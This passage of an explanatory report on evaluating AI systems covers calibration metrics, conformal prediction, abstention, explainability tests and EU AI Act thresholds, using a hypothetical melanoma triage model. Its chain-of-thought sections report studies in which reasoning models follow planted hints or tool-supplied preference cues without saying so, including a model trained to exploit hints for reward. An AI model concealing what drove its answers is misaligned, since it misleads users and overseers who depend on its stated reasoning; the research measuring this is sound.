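The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a poor value doesn't show which one is poor. It also depends on prevalence, so a low score isn't necessarily good. The triage model's score of 0.0177 is only about 9% better than the 0.0196 that software would score if it assigned every lesion a 2% probability. With the correct probability for each group, the model would score 0.0161, which is 18% better. Miscalibration therefore removes nearly half of the possible improvement.

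A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk overall. The intercept of −0.57 correctly indicates this, but it doesn't show which groups' risks are overestimated. If the company lowered all the log-odds by 0.57, the top group's prediction would fall from 50% to 36%, and the middle group's, which was already correct, would fall from 4% to 2.3%.

A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The triage model's 0.89 would count as good by the standard in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, which is a slope of 0.7 or more. But the slope can be close to 1 even when predicted risks are too high or too low overall. In a test on 894 women, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an AUROC of 0.91, as Van Calster and colleagues report, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.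 A good slope and intercept don't guarantee that the curve is close to the diagonal, so a report also needs the plot. The 2019 paper mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise curve. The triage test, with 200 melanomas, only just meets this.

### Why ECE changes with the bins and the sample

Many testers use ten bins of equal width. If all predictions in the triage model's lower two groups were under 10%, the first bin would contain 9,600 of the 10,000 lesions, with an average prediction of 1.0% and an observed rate of 0.8%. Nobody could tell from that bin whether the model separates a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk.

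Finer bins can reveal errors that cancel out in wider ones. The model flags 1,356 lesions, so it must flag the whole top group and 956 lesions from the middle one. Those 956 include 60 melanomas, and the middle group's 644 unflagged lesions include 4. Suppose the average prediction was 5% for the flagged part and 2.5% for the rest. The observed rates are 6.3% and 0.6%, so the middle group appeared perfectly calibrated because predictions were too low for the flagged part and too high for the rest. Splitting that group raises ECE from 0.0096 to 0.0120, even though the model and data are unchanged.

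Expected calibration error (ECE) is more sensitive to the choice of bins when predictions cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the confidence that GPT-5.2 stated on the MMLU questions, which was mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. Using 20 bins instead of 10 changed the model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Small test sets tend to inflate ECE because it uses absolute gaps, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of 20 cases with a true rate of 50%, the observed rate will be off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.9 in a bin of 2,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 test cases and 15 bins, and ECE was consistently large. A provider can therefore make a model look better calibrated just by testing it on more cases.

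Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases and two improved estimators. One estimates the error due to chance and subtracts it. The other uses as many bins as possible while the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next. This second estimator led to the same choice of method for correcting the probabilities as a more careful analysis for seven of ten networks, compared with three for ordinary ECE. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) reviews another approach, which replaces bins with smooth curves. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to converge on the true value without assumptions about the data.

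*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which testers can estimate reliably and more easily than ECE. For any range of predictions, they add up (outcome − prediction) over the cases in that range and divide by the total number of cases. The Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest absolute value that any range produces. For the three groups this is also 0.0096, because all the errors are overestimates. A small value can still hide a large error in a small group.

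### Overconfident and underconfident networks

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) started much of the current work on calibration. It showed that the large image and text classifiers of the time were overconfident, with average confidence well above their accuracy, although a small network designed in the 1990s was not. The paper also popularised temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. The ranking of answers for each case stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

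Evaluators can no longer safely assume that a model is overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image networks on the ImageNet benchmark and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. But the correction depends on the new data resembling the data used to fit it. On severely corrupted images, temperature scaling made the calibration of another network, EVA, worse.

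The ImageNet results also carried over poorly to medicine. On four sets of medical images, including about 10,000 images of skin lesions, convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, were better calibrated than the others. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration got worse along with accuracy, whereas on ImageNet the newer networks' calibration had improved. The company therefore can't cite a general result about its type of network instead of testing on its own photographs.

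### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Software can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers, for example "melanoma or mole" when it is unsure and "mole" when it is confident. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For 90% coverage, the common "split" version works as follows:

1. Set aside *n* cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
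2. For each case, compute 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 500 cases, this is the 451st.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 − its probability is no higher than that score.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 500, their score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the order. The chance that the set contains the true diagnosis is therefore at least 451/501, or 90%. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce larger sets. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means roughly that no one could tell if the new cases and the set-aside cases swapped places.

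The guarantee is an average over all patients, a serious weakness when one diagnosis is rare. In the triage example, software that always returned the set "benign" would have 98% coverage but never include melanoma. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder form of this problem in photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because coverage for ordinary moles was above it. Coverage for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma, was below the target.

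Testers can calibrate each diagnosis or patient group separately if they have enough cases. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that forecasts of Alzheimer's disease under-covered high-risk groups. Its corrections restored coverage for every high-risk group it had named except the rarest, which had fewer than 20 patients for calibration. They also failed to restore coverage for some rare combinations of risk factors.

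The guarantee can also fail when the data change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three clinics, and coverage fell below the target on slides from two others. Changing only the share of slides with tumours also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested five models of kidney disease on another hospital's patients, and coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. This was a harsher test, with 7 of the models' 24 inputs missing and the disease much rarer, and it included only 97 patients. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far coverage usually falls.

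Prediction sets are less useful when there are only two possible diagnoses, because a set that contains both gives the doctor no information. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that software could reach 90% coverage by giving only the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, only the wrong one in 10% and both in 10%, or by giving both in 90% and only the wrong one in 10%. A report should therefore give the coverage for each diagnosis and the share of sets of each size.

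### How sure is a language model?

Testers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer in three main ways. They can ask the model to state a probability. They can read the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer (the pieces of words it writes), if the provider makes them available. Or they can ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, and that users rely on the model's written answer because they rarely see token probabilities.

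Studies disagree about which confidence signal is best, partly because they measure the signals differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed. They changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

| Confidence signal | Average value | AUROC (right against wrong answers) |
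|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | the same in both cases | 0.702 |

Testers would conclude that stated confidence is the better signal if they used the bare question, but the worse one if they used the original prompt. The signal with the lower expected calibration error (ECE) changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. So a language model's calibration results are hard to interpret unless the report includes the full prompt.

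Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect and works with any commercial model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that some small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, which makes the signal almost useless for them. Larger models vary a good deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without inside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

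ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, because its Brier score equals the winner's to three decimal places and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The five models that did worse than random guessing are better evidence that users can't infer calibration from accuracy.

Measuring confidence by agreement between answers requires several runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Agreement can also be combined with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common answer from several attempts and averaged the confidence stated in the attempts that gave it. ECE was 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training in calibration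 reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, which narrowed the gap between them.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. On the GAIA tasks, however, agents' confidence has become no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it has become worse.

### Abstention

A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes a case to a person, usually because its confidence is below a set value. Any system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, so a report must give two figures together:

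- share answered = cases answered / all cases
- accuracy when answering = correct answers / cases answered

Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 570 right, and another answers all 1,000 and gets 900 right. The first has higher accuracy on the questions it answers, 95% against 90%, but it leaves 400 questions unanswered. To compare them fairly, the tester can compute the second model's accuracy on the 600 answers it was most confident in. Plotting each model's error rate against the share of questions answered gives a fuller comparison.

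The overall share answered can also hide who is left out. Suppose the triage software declined to assess 500 of the 10,000 lesions, including 15 of the melanomas it would have missed and 5 of those it would have caught. Its sensitivity on the remaining lesions would be 175 / 180, or 97%, instead of 90%. It would have assessed 95% of all lesions but only 90% of melanomas. The report should give the share answered for each group and describe what happens to patients whose lesions the software declines to assess.

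Dropping refusals from a calibration score favours models that refuse the hardest questions. To avoid this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. The rule is sensible, but many of the refusals were about copyright, so it also affected the scores of models that had refused for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

Testers need held-out cases from the same source and the same prompt to choose the confidence limit below which a system abstains. The prompt matters because Kim and Kang found an average token probability of 0.149 in one context and 0.732 in another, so a limit of 0.5 could reject most answers in the first and accept most in the second. Some developers let the system answer only when a conformal set contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against this because the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to those cases.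 They recommend selective classification, which sets the confidence limit so that accuracy on the answered cases meets a target with a stated probability.

### How much miscalibration is acceptable?

Eniolade's checklist required an ECE of 0.10 or less on outside patients. He fixed the limit before the analysis but didn't derive it from any use of the models. In the triage example, software that gave every lesion a 10% chance of melanoma would have an ECE of 0.08 and pass, although it overstated the average risk fivefold.

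A fixed ECE limit is useful to a developer who compares versions of one model on the same data with the same bins, but it can't be defended as an acceptance threshold for all uses. A proof by Rossellini and colleagues gives some support for a general limit. Suppose a decision-maker acts whenever the predicted probability is above *t*, and a false alarm counts as a loss of *t* and a missed case as a loss of 1 − *t*. Then no adjustment of the predictions could reduce the average loss by more than the ECE. But when the condition is rare, the losses are small too. At *t* = 3%, software that flagged nobody would have an average loss of only 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.019 per lesion, so an ECE limit of 0.10 guarantees nothing. The proof also concerns the true ECE, which testers can only estimate, with all the problems described above.

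The company can instead set the tolerance near the probability at which the decision changes. That probability depends on how the practices weigh missed melanomas against false alarms. Suppose they refer patients at a predicted probability of 3%, which is also the operating cut-off. A wrong prediction changes the decision only if the prediction and the true risk are on opposite sides of 3%. The criterion could therefore require the whole 95% interval for the observed rate to be above 3% among lesions predicted slightly above the cut-off, and below 3% among those predicted slightly below it.

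| Use of the prediction | Lesions checked | Observed rate (95% interval) | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer at 3% or more | 956 in the middle group, above 3% | 6.3% (4.9–8.0%) | above 3% | pass |
| Refer at 3% or more | 644 in the middle group, below 3% | 0.6% (0.2–1.6%) | below 3% | pass |
| Operate at once at 40% or more | 400 in the top group | 30% (26–35%) | above 40% | fail |

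The error in the top group doesn't affect referral, since the observed rate of 30% and the predicted 50% are both far above the 3% threshold. The last row shows a hypothetical second use, in which a dermatologist operates at once if the prediction is 40% or more and otherwise waits for a biopsy. If all 400 patients in the top group had predictions above 40%, they would all have immediate surgery, which would be unnecessary for 280 of them. Waiting would instead delay treatment for the 120 with melanoma. A 40% threshold implies that one delayed melanoma is as bad as 1.5 unnecessary operations, so the delays would be as bad as 180 unnecessary operations. The miscalibration therefore does as much harm as 100 unnecessary operations (280 minus 180), even though the model's ECE is 0.0096.

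This kind of criterion needs enough cases near the decision probability. The intervals in the first two rows easily exclude 3% because the observed rates are far from it. If the rate among the flagged lesions in the middle group had been 3.5%, the company would have needed about 5,000 of them, not 956, for the interval to exclude 3%.

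## Measuring explainability

Suppose the triage software shades parts of each photograph to show doctors which parts contributed most to a score such as "60% chance of melanoma", and the company's report therefore calls the model "explainable". The company could mean that the shading is faithful (it reflects what produced the score), stable (two photographs of the same lesion get much the same shading) or useful (doctors who see it make better decisions than doctors who see only the score).

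| Claim | How to measure it | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Change the input or the model and see whether the score or the explanation responds as it should | Engineers looking for faults, and auditors |
| Stable | Compare explanations for inputs that differ only in unimportant ways | Anyone who compares cases, such as a practice answering a complaint |
| Useful | Compare people's decisions with and without the explanation | The practices and their doctors |

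Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. For example, software that always shaded the centre of the photograph would be perfectly stable, and some doctors might find it reassuring, but the shading would have nothing to do with the model. It would also hide faults, such as the model reacting to the ink marks dermatologists sometimes draw beside suspicious lesions.

Stability is the easiest of the three to measure. If the software shades 100 squares of a grid on each of two photographs, and 60 of them coincide, the overlap is 60 of the 140 squares shaded on at least one photograph, or 43%. But a high overlap is only desirable if the model works the same way on both photographs. If blur makes the model rely on colour instead of the lesion's border, a faithful explanation has to change too. A report should therefore give the change in the score next to the overlap.

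### Masking the shaded regions

The most common test of faithfulness removes the features that the explanation marked as important and measures how far the score falls. For one lesion, with invented figures, it goes like this:

1. The tester runs the model on the original photograph and gets a predicted risk of 0.60.
2. The tester covers the shaded regions with grey and runs the model again. The risk falls to 0.20, a drop of 0.40.
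3. On fresh copies, the tester covers randomly chosen regions of the same total size, many times over. The average risk is 0.50, a drop of 0.10.
4. The explanation beats chance by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Comparing with random regions is necessary because covering any part of a photograph may lower the score. The result for one lesion is weak evidence, so a report should give the average margin over a few hundred lesions, with a confidence interval.

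The test assumes that the model treats a covered region as missing evidence. But the model was not trained on images of skin with grey patches, so the risk may have fallen to 0.20 because the image was unusual. The random patches only partly correct for this, since a patch over the lesion may distort the model's output more than a patch over healthy skin. The tester could blur the regions instead. If the risk then fell to 0.40 for the shaded regions and 0.55 for random ones, the margin would be 0.15, half as large, even though the model and the explanation were the same.

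Random regions are also a weak baseline, because most of them miss the lesion. Suppose a simple program that outlines the lesion, with no access to the model, picks regions that lower the risk to 0.22. The explanation beats that program by only 0.02, so the doctor learns little from it beyond the fact that the model used the lesion. A good explanation can also do badly on this test. If an irregular border and an uneven colour are each enough for a high risk score, covering only one of them doesn't change the score, even though the model used both.

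### Retraining and scrambled weights

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the unfamiliar images by retraining:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels it ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

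The new networks were trained on images with grey patches, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the information is gone. Several popular explanation methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. But this test assumes that the new network needs the same evidence as the old one. When the researchers removed a random 90% of pixels and retrained, accuracy on ordinary photographs was still about 64%, compared with about 77% on intact ones. A network that can so easily use other pixels instead will make a correct explanation look bad. The test also takes a lot of computation, and it rates an explanation method on a kind of data, while the practices want to know about the one network they are buying.

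In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues computed explanations for a set of images, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer. They recomputed the explanations for the same images and measured how similar they were to the originals. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that hardly changes can't be describing what the trained network learned. One well-known method, guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same maps after they randomized the upper layers. Its maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, which are in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

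This check assumes that the similarity measure detects the differences that matter. It takes little compute and its failures are informative, but a pass means little, because a method that shaded regions at random, using the weights as its random seed, would also pass.

### Explanation methods disagree, and so do their scores

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that widely used explanation methods often identify different features as the most important for the same prediction, or rank them in a different order. The data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way to choose between methods and often fell back on a favourite. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) examined scores used to rate such methods. It found that small differences in how testers compute a score have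 a large effect on it, and that rankings based on the scores can be untrustworthy.

Whether an explanation meets a pass mark depends on all of these choices. If the practices required a margin of at least 0.20, the triage model's explanation would pass with grey patches, fail with blurred ones and fail badly when compared with the program that outlines lesions. As with performance metrics, a company that makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that passes.

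### Hints in the question

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which looks like a ready-made explanation. To check whether it is faithful, testers plant a hint:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
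4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

One test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a question and, if the model changes its answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. This assumes that the hint caused the change. Some models also change their answers between identical runs, and the test then wrongly counts the reasoning as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. Asking the question several times without the hint would show how often the answer changes anyway.

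The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

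*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence on its answers 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the runs with a hint in the text, or 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more than size. Models acknowledged a supposed leak from the answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, which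 may have raised the rates.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. Many commercial models show at most a summary of their reasoning, so outside testers can judge only that.

The faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Each model in Young's study answered 2,490 questions with a text hint. Qwen3.5-27B changed its answer to follow the hint on 1,308 of them and failed to acknowledge the hint in 31.7% of those cases, or about 415 questions. Seed-1.6-Flash had the worst faithfulness rate, failing to acknowledge the hint in 60.3% of cases, but it switched on only 612 questions, so this happened on fewer questions, about 369. A deployer who wants to know how often a model will follow a hint without acknowledging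 it needs this count as a share of all questions asked. If a model rarely follows hints, the faithfulness rate is also very uncertain, because 15 acknowledgements in 20 switches give a 95% interval from 53% to 89%.

### The same answers, scored twice

Measuring faithfulness still requires deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to vote on the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, rated 69.7% faithful. The table applies an invented pass mark of 80% to five of the models.

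| Model | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verdicts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | pass, pass |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | pass, fail |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | pass, fail |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% | fail, pass |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | fail, fail |

Seven of the 12 models pass with keywords and panel, and three pass with Claude Sonnet 4. The choice between the two methods changes the verdict for six models. Adding questions wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the confidence intervals for the two overall rates are already less than two points wide and far apart.

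The scorers disagree because they apply different criteria. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reject such texts because they don't give the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Of the 2,034 cases with an expert's opinion, 883 passed only with keywords and panel, and two passed only with Claude Sonnet 4. Young considers both readings defensible and recommends reporting the range. The stricter reading seems better for an auditor, because a text that mentions the professor and then presents the conclusion as independent is misleading.

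### Is silence unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to this approach. They argue that any short text leaves things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test, from three small models, and applied two other tests. The first replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed over 20% of the answers, which means the reasoning had contributed to those answers. The second made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test passed. Gemma-3-4b did better than Llama on the first test and worse on the second, so the choice of test again affects which model looks faithful.

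They also sampled many answers to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take this as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of samples has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples. The increase comes from drawing more samples and doesn't explain why the other 87% omit the hint.

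The general point is sound, and a report shouldn't call reasoning "false" just because it omits a hint. But the difference between "unfaithful" and "incomplete" matters less to someone who gets one answer with one explanation. If a loan officer reads four sensible reasons for a refusal and the deciding factor was a fifth, the explanation has failed in either case. The test with dots doesn't show that the reasoning is an accurate account either, because an invented argument can also change an answer.

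*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models but still showed some unfaithful reasoning.

Agents raise a further problem because much of what influences them arrives through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political ones. The clue was either in the user's message or in data that a tool returned, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from emails or notes. All 15 models were less likely to write that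 they were adapting the answer when the clue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Among all answers given with a clue, the share that followed the preference without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool. The comparison reduces but doesn't remove cases in which the answer would have followed the preference without the clue.

Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in openness between clues from tools and clues in the user's message for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for adapted answers in transcripts from eight of the models. Its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.73, and when the clue came from a tool, it did not do detectably better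 reading the reasoning than reading the answer alone. A developer who tests only clues in the user's message will therefore probably overestimate how much an agent's reasoning reveals.

Developers also make broader claims about written reasoning. In its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the model's verbalized reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". A model could fit this description by doing what it wrote it would do, even if it left out its reasons.

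### What explanations do to people's decisions

Testing whether explanations are useful requires a trial with people in which the control group sees the same model predictions without the explanations. Otherwise, the trial cannot separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of the predictions.

*Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials that compared people given only an AI's predictions with people also given heatmaps, which highlight the regions behind a prediction. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Performance was higher with heatmaps, by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 points for the radiologists.

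*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), the study closest to the triage example, found no such gain. The 116 clinicians tested made more accurate diagnoses with the AI's help. Adding explanations did not detectably improve accuracy further, but it did increase the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system. A likely reason for the difference is that an inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see a scratch, whereas a doctor shown the highlighted area still has to judge whether the mole is malignant.

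Higher trust is harmful when the model is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians recognize a bad model. In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. When the predictions came with heatmaps, which should have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant areas, accuracy was still 9.1 points below that baseline, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

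A trial should therefore report decisions separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Suppose the practices let doctors overrule the triage software. Without shading, doctors follow 85% of the 180 correct flags and refer 70% of the 20 melanomas that the model missed, for a total of 153 + 14 = 167 referrals. With shading, they follow 87% of the correct flags but refer only 50% of the missed melanomas, for a total of about 157 + 10 = 167. Reporting only the totals would hide the fact that doctors overlook four more of the model's missed melanomas when they see the shading.

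### A pass mark, a trial or a simpler model

The argument for a numerical threshold is that a developer can't meet it with persuasive wording. A fixed number also lets engineers notice when a new version's explanations get worse. But nobody knows how much harm results from a masking margin of 0.15 compared with one of 0.30, so a threshold for this metric can't be justified by the harm it would prevent. Setting a target can also distort what is being measured. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention hints instead of reflecting what actually drove the answer.

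A task-based criterion restores the connection to harm. The practices could require that doctors with shading refer no fewer of the missed melanomas than doctors without it, within a stated margin. Such a trial is slow, and its result applies only to the kinds of doctors and cases it includes. With only 20 missed melanomas in the test set, the company would need many doctors and extra difficult cases. It would also have to repeat the trial if it changed the display.

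A documentation requirement takes less work than an acceptance criterion. The company would state the explanation method, the tests it ran, the comparisons it used and the failures it found. This lets an expert reader spot a weak test, but a model can't fail a documentation requirement, so an acceptance criterion is still needed where people will act on the explanations.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, the international specification on explainability, is closer to documentation and guidance than to a pass mark. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply. ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. An explanation must therefore be faithful, giving the real reasons, and useful to a named audience. The specification sets out the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators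 and others, and sorts methods by properties such as completeness, depth and the expertise of the audience. It also includes evaluating the explanations during verification and validation. An annex covers confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, the risks that the human studies illustrate. If the company says only that it followed ISO/IEC TS 6254, the practices still have no evidence of whether the shading is any good, whatever the law separately requires the company to disclose.

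For the triage model, a sensible combination would be to reject any explanation method that fails the check with scrambled weights, use the masking margin only to compare versions under a fixed protocol, and require a trial before claiming that the shading helps doctors. If the practices refer every flagged patient regardless of the shading, the company could leave it out.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, would avoid most of these tests by using models that people can read directly. She argues that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She points to a short list of rules, based on age and criminal record, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as a proprietary system used in American courts.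 ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft calls this direct readability "intrinsic interpretability" and notes that models with millions of parameters don't usually have it.

Her argument is strong for tables of data with meaningful columns, and a provider that uses a complex model there should show how much accuracy a simple model would lose. Her argument is weaker for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. A network could first estimate features such as an irregular border and then combine them in a short formula. The doctor could understand the formula but not how the network estimated the features, so the company would have to test those estimates against dermatologists' judgements.

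Even readable models need to be tested with users. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake.

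## What law and standards require

The company must also obey the law wherever it sells the triage software. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require providers of "high-risk" systems to choose metrics and thresholds before they test, to justify the metrics, and to tell deployers how accurate the system is. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy, and the European standards meant to fill in the details probably won't either. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices individually, so it can consider whether a particular result is good enough for the device's intended use.

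A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as education, law enforcement and public services, or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect melanoma detectors to be high-risk because they are medical devices of this kind. Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

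### Thresholds before testing

The European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must control the risks it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains after these measures, called residual risk, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

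Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. The phrase most naturally means an acceptance threshold for a rate such as sensitivity. It could conceivably mean the operating cut-off, which is often a limit on a predicted probability, but a cut-off is a setting of the system under test. The provider could also build sampling error into the acceptance threshold, for example by requiring the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to reach a stated value.

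The word "prior" rules out picking a threshold to fit the results. But Article 9 doesn't require the provider to file its thresholds with anyone before the test, so an inspector who suspected a late change would depend on the provider's own records.

| Provision | Duty of the provider | What the triage company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5) | Reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable | Decide what rate of missed melanomas is acceptable |
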